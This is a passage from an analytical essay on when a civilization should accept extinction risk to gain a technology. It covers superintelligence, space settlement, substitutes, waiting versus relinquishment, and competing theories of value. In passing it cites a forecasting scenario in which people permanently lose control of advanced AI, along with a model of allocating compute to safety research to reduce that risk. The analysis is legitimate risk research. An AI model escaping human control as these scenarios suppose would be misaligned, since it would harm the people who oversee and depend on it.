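The table measures value by the number of lives, and the limits in its lower rows would fall if each extra life added less value than the one before. A catastrophe could also be milder than extinction. If the survivors could still achieve a fifth of the best future's value, D would be negative, and the limit in the 90 percent row would rise from 10 percent to 12.5 percent.

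Other dangers that are equally likely with or without the technology lower V and v by the same proportion, so they don't change the break-even risk of extinction.

### The chance that nothing else will do the job

Nobody knows in advance how good the substitutes will be. The following calculation, which is this reference's own, allows for that uncertainty. Let c be the probability that the technology could do its job and nothing else ever could, so that people without it would lose nearly everything. Suppose that substitutes would otherwise recover all of V. The future without the technology is then worth about (1 − c) × V on average. If a catastrophe means extinction:

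break-even risk ≈ (V − (1 − c) × V) ÷ V = c

People lose everything with probability p if they develop the technology, and nearly everything with probability c if they give it up. They should choose the option with the smaller probability of loss.

The size of the future cancels out of the break-even risk. A 10 percent chance of having no substitute justifies a 10 percent risk whether the best future holds 10³² lives or 10⁵². Impressive figures for what a technology could do also matter less than they seem to, because they measure V, not c.

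For people who count lives, a 1 percent chance that brain emulation requires atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would justify a risk of about 1 percent, if substitutes could do everything else APM could do. A 10 percent chance that people could never reach technological maturity without superintelligence would justify a risk of about 10 percent. For space settlement as a whole, c is close to 1 because nobody can live around other stars without going there, so critics of settlement have to base their case on its dangers.

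*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent probability to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. A researcher who puts p, the risk from superintelligence, at 20 percent and c at 10 percent should prefer never building it to building it today, while one who agrees about p but puts c at 50 percent should prefer building it today. Experts often argue about p, but c matters just as much, and nobody seems to have surveyed them about it.

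Substitutes that are slightly worse forever raise the limit too. If they recover a share s of the best future whenever they exist:

break-even risk ≈ 1 − (1 − c) × s

If c is 1 percent and substitutes are 99 percent as good, the limit is about 2 percent, because a permanent loss of 1 percent counts as much as a 1 percent chance of having no substitute at all.

It is hard to show by argument alone that c is extremely small. Bostrom points out that when a scientific analysis finds a tiny probability of disaster, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much larger. The same is true when an engineer calculates a one-in-a-million chance that no substitute can work. If such calculations go wrong one time in a hundred, c could be close to 1 percent. (Tiny estimates of p deserve the same suspicion.) A working substitute would be far better evidence that c is small, so someone who wants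 to give up APM forever could help their case by funding reversible computer chips.

### Why a bigger future can lower the limit

People who expect an enormous future sometimes have much less reason to take risks. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) calculates a break-even point for speeding up science, which makes people healthier and richer but may also help terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner.

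If science moved more slowly, people would still get most of the long-run future, only a little later. Call the value of that future F, and let b be the extra benefit of faster science. Then V is F + b and v is F, so for an extinction risk:

break-even risk = b ÷ (F + b)

Suppose a technology's benefit is worth one year of the world's present welfare. If the long-run future is worth 100 such years, people should accept a risk of up to about 1 percent of losing that future in exchange for the benefit. If it is worth a billion such years, they should accept a risk of only one in a billion.

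Clancy takes forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants. About half were experts on the risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting near-term events. If engineered viruses could kill many people but never end civilization, faster science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15 percent of the population a year. Both groups expected far fewer deaths than that.

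The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear, because the experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of Clancy's model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters. But for someone who counts even Bostrom's smallest future, a billion years on Earth, their lower estimate is probably still too high to justify faster science, unless faster science also made people safer.

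A large future raises the break-even risk if people need the technology to have that future, and lowers it if they would have that future anyway. When it is uncertain whether the technology can be replaced, both effects apply, and c measures the balance between them.

### Now, later or never

A high break-even risk shows only that developing the technology is better than never developing it. People could also wait, and waiting is often better than either.

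Suppose a technology has no substitute, and launching it today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Launching now would secure half the value of the best future on average, while never launching would secure almost none. But if a century of research would cut the risk to 5 percent, and other dangers had a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization in the meantime, waiting would secure 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

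Binder's simple timing model from 2021, which Bostrom summarizes, shows when to stop waiting. It weighs the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence against the background risk that builds up every year before the launch. Another year of research is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

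yearly gain in the chance of success ÷ chance of success = yearly background risk

If a year of research would raise the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent, the proportional gain is 1.25 percent. People should wait unless other dangers have more than a 1.25 percent chance of destroying them that year.

If research keeps reducing the launch risk at a steady rate r, and the yearly background risk is h, the rule becomes:

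launch when the risk has fallen to h ÷ (h + r)

The table applies this to a launch risk that starts at 50 percent.

| Yearly background risk | Research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year | Research cuts it by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Wait 17 years, launch at 9% | Wait 3 months, launch at 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wait 38 years, launch at 0.9% | Wait 170 years, launch at 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wait 59 years, launch at 0.09% | Wait 391 years, launch at 1% |
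| 1 in 100,000 | Wait 81 years, launch at 0.009% | Wait 619 years, launch at 0.1% |

These limits are far below 19 percent, the risk at which people alive today would launch in Bostrom's simplest model if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. A civilization can wait longer because it outlives its members. Even the longest wait in the table takes up less than a millionth of a billion-year future.

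Research may not keep improving safety at a steady rate. If it stalls, waiting longer gains nothing, and only then do people have to choose between launching and never launching. They should launch if the remaining risk is below the break-even risk. Giving the technology up forever is best only if the remaining risk is above the break-even risk and nobody will ever find a way to reduce it. The second condition is a very bold prediction about the next billion years.

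A permanent promise has one advantage over waiting, because people who keep it can't build the technology by mistake. Suppose people who keep their options open have a probability q of eventually destroying themselves with the technology, and otherwise reach the best future. By the same reasoning as before, they should make the promise only if q is greater than c.

The gain from waiting depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computers among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. The model covers the period from the automation of software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Its figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and there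 is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control.

In one of Gan's plans, the company first uses all its computers for safety research and then resumes development at the original pace. Its supply of computers quadruples every year, so after a year's delay it can keep that pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the forecasters' judgments imply. The plan delays the technology by no more than a year, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

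Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, so removing 67 points would easily justify a delay of one year. The 8 percent figure is only as reliable as the judgments behind it, but for anyone who counts the whole future, a one-year wait would be a mistake only if the research were almost useless.

Waiting is less useful if dangerous systems are already running. Gan separates the danger of operating the current AI model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. A company that slows down without learning anything spends more months exposed to its current model's danger, and the next step is no safer. Safety research may be more productive late in development, but saving it for then leaves the earlier systems less well protected. The best moment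 for a pause depends on which of these effects is larger.

### How long people would last without the technology

A civilization that delays a technology or gives it up still faces every other danger. At a constant extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, it would last 100,000 years on average. A constant population of a billion on Earth would then live a total of 10¹⁴ person-years on average, instead of 10¹⁸.

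The fossil record limits how large the natural part of this risk can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk were a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower still. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago, the one-in-ten limit drops to 1 in 870,000 a year.

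People can only look back on a past that their species survived, which might make the past seem safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several versions of this objection. If natural risks were very high, the few species that survived long enough to produce scientists would mostly have done so quickly, and those scientists would find that their species had a short history. Humans have a long history. In the simplest model, correcting for this effect raises the limits on natural risk by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if scientists almost never appear early in a species' history, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. Other species provide a partial check on the result. The typical human-like species lasted between 600,000 and a million years, and the highest estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per species per million years.

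| Yearly risk | What the figure represents | Average survival within a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Natural risk is almost certainly below this | 14,000 years |
| 1 in 87,000 | Natural risk is probably below this, judging by our species | 87,000 years |
| 1 in 870,000 | Natural risk is probably below this, judging by our genus | 870,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million | Traditional estimate for asteroids alone | 100 million years |
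| 1 in a billion | For comparison | 630 million years |

The limits are upper bounds on natural extinction risk, so humanity might last far longer than the table's first three rows suggest. People can also reduce these risks, for instance by deflecting asteroids.

Human-made risks are probably much larger than natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one such war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, over four times the highest limit on natural risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Ord gives engineered diseases a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century, which is also roughly 1 in 3,000 a year, though other researchers they cite call extinction from such diseases extremely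 unlikely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also warn that modern civilization may be fragile in ways our ancestors' small bands were not, so a natural disaster our ancestors survived could do more damage now.

At a risk of 1 in 3,000 a year, a civilization would last only 3,000 years on average. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this as its main argument against stopping technological progress as a whole. A civilization that froze its technology would keep whatever yearly risk it had at that moment, and any constant risk eventually makes disaster nearly certain. Going back to an earlier level of technology would not help for long. If the world returned to its condition in 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one would presumably end in disaster.

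Bostrom makes a similar point by comparing humanity to a rocket. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for years or coast through space for ages, but if the pilot tries to save fuel by hovering in midair, it will crash when the fuel runs out. He thinks humanity is now in midair and should aim for a safe path to maturity instead of trying to stay where it is.

This is a strong argument against giving up all progress, but a much weaker one against giving up a single technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that some dangers are one-off gambles, which people can avoid by never taking them. (Postponing such a gamble helps only if people learn how to make it safer.) They also accept that speeding up vaccines and discouraging the engineering of diseases may work better than changing the pace of everything. And they expect richer societies to spend more on safety, so that the yearly risk rises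 for a time and then falls. A civilization that gave up one dangerous technology could still grow rich and develop defenses, so its yearly risk could fall as well.

### When one technology protects against another

Giving up a technology loses much more value if the technology would have protected people from another danger. Suppose substitutes could do all of a superintelligence's other work, but only a superintelligence could remove a lasting extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Without it, civilization would survive for about 100,000 years on average, or 0.01 percent of a billion years, so the break-even risk would be 99.99 percent. The value of c therefore has to account for protection, which may be the most important job of a superintelligence.

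The order in which technologies arrive matters too. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, engineered diseases have a 20 percent chance, and a superintelligence that goes well would remove the danger from the diseases. Humanity then has a 90 percent chance of surviving both if superintelligence comes first, but a 72 percent chance (0.8 × 0.9) if the diseases do. Clancy worries about the diseases coming first, because a donor who speeds up biology might give terrorists new weapons before AI has produced defenses against them.

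In this example, people who gave up superintelligence would face the diseases without its help and have an 80 percent chance of surviving, compared with 90 percent with it. But if better vaccines and air filters cut the danger from the diseases to 5 percent, their chance of surviving would rise to 95 percent, and giving up superintelligence would be the safer choice.

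## Whether the size of the future should decide

All these limits come from counting every future life equally. On that assumption, if people could never leave the Earth without some technology, they should accept a 99.99999999999999 percent risk of extinction to get it. Most people would find that absurd, and philosophers have several theories that would explain why. Some of these theories reduce the loss from relinquishment to zero, but some also make extinction less bad, which raises the acceptable risk again.

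### If happy people never exist

On one view, creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, so the 10⁵² possible lives don't count in the calculation. The reasoning is that someone who dies young loses the rest of their life, but if nobody ever settles Andromeda, there is no one there to miss out.

If the only people who count are those who exist or will exist anyway, the break-even risk for settling distant galaxies falls to zero. But extinction also becomes less bad, because only those people's lives count as lost. For their own sake, they might accept a very high risk, up to 97 percent in Bostrom's simplest model, to get a technology that could cure aging.

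The view that creating happy people is neutral leads to a contradiction. Suppose settlers could fill a planet with people whose lives are worth 50 on some scale of wellbeing, or with the same people living lives worth 90. If creating them is neutral, each outcome is exactly as good as an empty planet, so the two must be equally good. But the second is better for everyone who lives there. A defender can reply that a full planet and an empty one can't be compared in value, but then giving up settlement has an opportunity cost of indefinite size rather than none.

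Suffering is also a problem for this view. Nearly everyone thinks it is bad to create a person who will only suffer. If suffering counts against a new life and happiness never counts in its favor, almost any large future looks worse than none.

Other theories count new lives, but not all of them as gains. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) mentions critical-level views, on which a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. Suppose that level is 20. If 10⁵² emulated minds each had a wellbeing of 21, they would add 10⁵² units of value. If each had a wellbeing of 19, they would subtract the same amount, and giving up emulation would be a huge gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that digital minds could fall below the critical level if they are happy but exist only long enough to do one job.

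### Is stagnation as bad as extinction?

Bostrom calls both extinction and permanent stagnation existential catastrophes. Extinction kills everyone alive, which almost every moral theory condemns. Stagnation may kill no one, and it is a catastrophe mainly for people who want to maximize future wellbeing, including that of people who might never exist. On most other views, a comfortable civilization that stays on Earth for a billion years has done well. A defender of relinquishment can therefore argue that it replaces a disaster nearly everyone fears with an outcome that only some people consider a disaster.

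This argument works only if the stagnation is comfortable. A civilization that stagnated before it could cure most diseases would be bad for everyone who fell ill, on any theory. One that could never defend itself against natural disasters might die out. Some people, like Max More, value discovery for its own sake. The argument works well for technologies whose main use is to enlarge the population, such as intergalactic probes, but is much weaker for medicine.

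### Value that grows more slowly than population

Perhaps another million happy lives matter less when there are already a quadrillion. One simple version lets value follow the logarithm of the number of life-years, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years (10¹⁸ life-years) would score 18, and settling every habitable planet within reach (10³⁴) would score 34. If extinction scores zero:

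break-even risk = (34 − 18) ÷ 34 = 47%

Going from there to emulated minds around every star (10⁵⁴ life-years) would justify a risk of 20 ÷ 54, or 37 percent.

These look like sensible numbers, but they depend on an arbitrary choice. A logarithm is zero at one, so the calculation treats extinction as equal to a future in which one person lives for one more year. In general:

break-even risk = (log V − log v) ÷ (log V − log z)

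Here V and v are the life-years with and without the technology, and z is the number of life-years that we treat as equal to extinction. If z is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so extinction is infinitely bad and no risk of it is acceptable. It is more natural to count past life-years too. Around 100 billion people have lived so far, for a total of roughly 10¹² life-years, so a history that ended today would score 12.

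| Life-years treated as equal to extinction | Risk worth taking to leave Earth | Risk worth taking to add emulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 47% | 37% |
| 10¹² (history so far) | 73% | 48% |
| 10¹⁷ (a tenth of the future on Earth) | 94% | 54% |

The theory alone can therefore support almost any answer. Value also has to grow extremely slowly with life-years before the break-even risk changes much. If value rose with the square root of life-years, the two futures would be worth 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, and the break-even risk for leaving Earth would still be 99.999999 percent.

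The loss disappears if value has a ceiling that people can reach on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy, living on Earth or nearby. By a plain count of lives, this utopia is far worse than a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Anyone who finds that conclusion unbelievable has a good reason to think there is a ceiling. If common-sense utopia reached 80 percent of that ceiling, people who had it should accept at most a 20 percent chance of extinction in pursuit of anything better.

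MacAskill and Moorhouse reply by asking what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which is probably vast and full of other beings, then everything humanity does adds only a tiny amount to the total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so doubling our part of the universe would still roughly double the value we add, as if there were no ceiling.

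The ceiling could instead apply only to what humanity adds, but suffering complicates this version. Suppose one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and suffering counts separately in the same way. A civilization around 10²² stars that was perfect except for one miserable solar system would lose more than half the possible value. If suffering is instead subtracted from happiness before the ceiling is applied, a million galaxies of misery balanced by enough happiness score zero, and one more happy solar system lifts the score halfway to the maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that jump implausible. They think counting suffering separately is more natural, but then a mostly great future has to be almost free of suffering, which is very hard to achieve. These problems don't refute the ceiling, but they show that it is hard to state in a form that simply makes large futures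 unimportant.

### Tiny chances of enormous futures

People who reject the 99.99999999999999 percent figure may object to staking everything on a chance of one in 10¹⁶, rather than to large numbers themselves. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid such bets. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works 99.9 percent of the time. Each later ticket offers ten times as many years as the one before, with a chance of working only 0.1 percent lower.

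Each swap looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them the prize is 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years and the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that the whole sequence is worth making. A timid theory implies that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it, so one of the swaps should be rejected. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

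A civilization could face the same kind of sequence. *The train to crazy town* describes the philosopher Thomas Hurka's example of a button with a 51 percent chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. The break-even risk for doubling is 50 percent, so someone who maximizes expected value should press it. If the offer is repeated, they should press every time, and after 100 presses the chance that anything is left is about 6 in 10³⁰.

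Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory also leads to an obsession with infinity, because it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above a certain finite one. Someone who followed it strictly would have to ignore Bostrom's totals and ask only whether having the technology or giving it up offered better odds of endless life.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts such bets anyway. He considers a donor who can save one life for certain or give $2,000 to research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Most people would save the life, but Wilkinson distrusts that intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

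His main argument is that refusing has stranger consequences. If value has a ceiling, the worth of a new galaxy of happy people depends on how close the universe's total value, counting everyone who has ever lived, already is to that ceiling. So whether people should give up self-replicating probes might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about remote galaxies that nobody can affect. This is a real drawback, though I doubt everyone will find it worse than accepting near-certain extinction.

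Ignoring every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold doesn't help, because any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each unlikely enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, which is to set aside the very best and very worst ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties. This rule is still timid, and they think it has the same problems as other timid rules.

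The dispute has a limited effect on the case for relinquishment. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a million, the highest acceptable risk for an irreplaceable technology falls to 99.9999 percent, and they may ignore the possibility that no substitute exists if its probability is below that threshold. A 10 percent risk, or a 1 percent chance that brain emulation requires atomically precise manufacturing, is far above any reasonable threshold.

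### How long the future is likely to last

The largest totals also require people to survive for billions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad supposes that each century has the same value and the same risk r of extinction:

expected value of the future = value of one century × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk to humanity is 20 percent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent. People who think humanity is in great danger should therefore expect a short future, which makes removing one danger among many less valuable.

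Other dangers to human survival don't change a technology's break-even risk if its benefits arrive immediately, but the benefits of settling the stars would come much later. If those dangers carry a 20 percent chance of extinction each century, people have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving 50 centuries to enjoy them.

The technology might also be what makes people safe. Thorstad discusses the "time of perils", the idea that humanity only has to get through a few dangerous centuries before it becomes much safer. Suppose that without some technology the risk stays at 20 percent a century forever, and that with it the risk eventually drops to 0.1 percent. His formula gives:

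| Centuries until the technology makes people safe | Expected value of the future, in centuries | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 641 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 111 | 96% |
| 20 | 15 | 74% |
| 50 | 4.01 | 0.4% |

Without the technology the future is worth four centuries, so a protection that takes 5,000 years to arrive is hardly worth any risk.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser and more united, but several nations already hold at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting everyone would give such a nation at most twenty times as many people to protect, which he thinks is far too little. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that humanity probably needs "a real game-changer" and considers whether settlement could be one. Thorstad also sets aside the argument that matters most for superintelligence,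 which is that AI could end the danger.

The expected future is short only if we are nearly certain that the risk will never fall. Even a 1 percent chance that people will last a billion years adds 100,000 centuries to the expected future. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes this objection, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that both a very high and a very low probability of surviving that long would be overconfident. I find this objection convincing. It also means that most of the expected value lies in the minority of cases where civilization becomes very safe.

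In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2020), Tarsney questions whether people's decisions keep making a difference. If other events have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping out a decision's effect, that effect has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The case for acting on the far future can then rest on small chances of enormous benefits, which brings back the problem of recklessness. A promise kept forever avoids part of this difficulty because nobody reverses it, but a later disaster or a new substitute for the technology could still make the promise irrelevant.

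### How good a surviving future would be

Humanity could keep every technology and survive, yet still waste most of the future's potential value. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but he expects the future, if it does survive, to be less than a tenth as good as it could be. If the figures were exactly 80 percent and a tenth, removing all the risk to survival would gain 2 percent of the best future's value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72 percent.

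He and Moorhouse argue that many things have to go right together. People might mistreat digital minds, misunderstand wellbeing, or let whoever arrives first claim the galaxies. If the value of a future is the product of factors like these, one serious mistake can ruin a future that is excellent in other ways. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is a half, but the average future is worth only about 3 percent of the maximum.

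If people would achieve the same share of what is possible in either future, the break-even risk stays the same. But the technology may change that share. Suppose it doubles the available resources but starts a race to claim them, so that people achieve 4 percent of what is possible instead of 10 percent. If the future without the technology is worth 10, the future with it is worth 8, and people should give it up even if it carries no risk of extinction. The expected loss from giving it up is then negative, although the opportunity cost can't be. Conversely, a superintelligence that helped people make wiser choices and raised their share from 10 to 20 percent would justify a 50 percent risk of extinction even if it added no resources.

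*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction, though such futures are easy to imagine. Including such futures would make risky technologies look worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that people may reach a narrow target by aiming at it. For example, very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers look for the ones that do. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a small share of the maximum value can still be a wonderful place to live.

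### Is our universe too small to care about?

The computer scientist Wei Dai reached a surprising conclusion by taking large numbers even more seriously. *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (Dai 2014) starts from the "moral parliament", Bostrom and Ord's model in which a person unsure about ethics imagines delegates for each theory bargaining over what to do.

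Suppose the delegates had to bargain before learning whether their universe had room for 10⁵² lives or 10⁷⁰. The delegate who counts lives would happily give up all influence in the small universe for slightly more in the large one, since even a millionth of 10⁷⁰ is a trillion times 10⁵². The other delegates, who care about people alive now or about fairness, would accept. If we then find ourselves in the small universe, perhaps we should act as if they had made that deal, and decide using theories that give no weight to size.

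Dai later wrote, in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, that someone who counts lives may reject this argument for various reasons. One obvious reason is that nobody made the deal, and nobody in a larger universe will keep the other side of it. The bargain also depends on valuing a life as much in a huge universe as in a small one. A delegate who cared about all possible universes roughly equally, whatever their size, would have no reason to trade.

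### What each view implies for relinquishment

The table applies some of these theories to two losses. In one, people can never leave the Earth. In the other, they have emulated minds around every star, but their computers are forever a thousand times less efficient.

| Theory of value | Break-even risk if people could never leave Earth | Break-even risk if computers stayed a thousand times less efficient |
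|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 99.9% |
| The same, ignoring chances below one in a million | 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| Logarithm, with extinction equal to history so far | 73% | 7% |
| Logarithm, with extinction equal to one life-year | 47% | 6% |
| A ceiling that people reach on Earth | 0% | 0% |
| Creating happy people is neutral | 0%, unless people alive now benefit | 0%, unless people alive now benefit |

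The theories differ most on lasting inefficiency. A thousandfold gap in computing is almost as bad as extinction for someone who counts lives, but a modest loss on a logarithmic view. Under Dai's bargain, theories like those in the last two rows would determine the choice. Thorstad's argument supports giving up technologies whose benefits arrive late, unless they also make people safer, and MacAskill's supports giving up those that would lead people to use the future badly. If a substitute can do everything the technology would, equally well and just as soon, the break-even risk is zero on every theory in the table.

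Someone who is unsure which theory is right could average them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three equally likely theories. One sets no ceiling on value and gives common-sense utopia almost none, while the other two set ceilings and value it at 80 percent of the best future. The average is 53 percent, so people who already had that utopia should accept up to a 47 percent risk of losing everything for a chance at the best future.

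This method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that assumption. In the 1920s astronomers began to realize that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, people should then have given the theory without a ceiling less than a billionth of its former weight when judging any fixed number of lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse find other methods more plausible, and those methods give that theory more influence, which raises the acceptable risk.

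People could also leave the choice between these theories to later generations. MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep humanity's options open. A conditional ban could be one, since later generations could lift it if they came to think the size of the future mattered more than the ban's founders believed.
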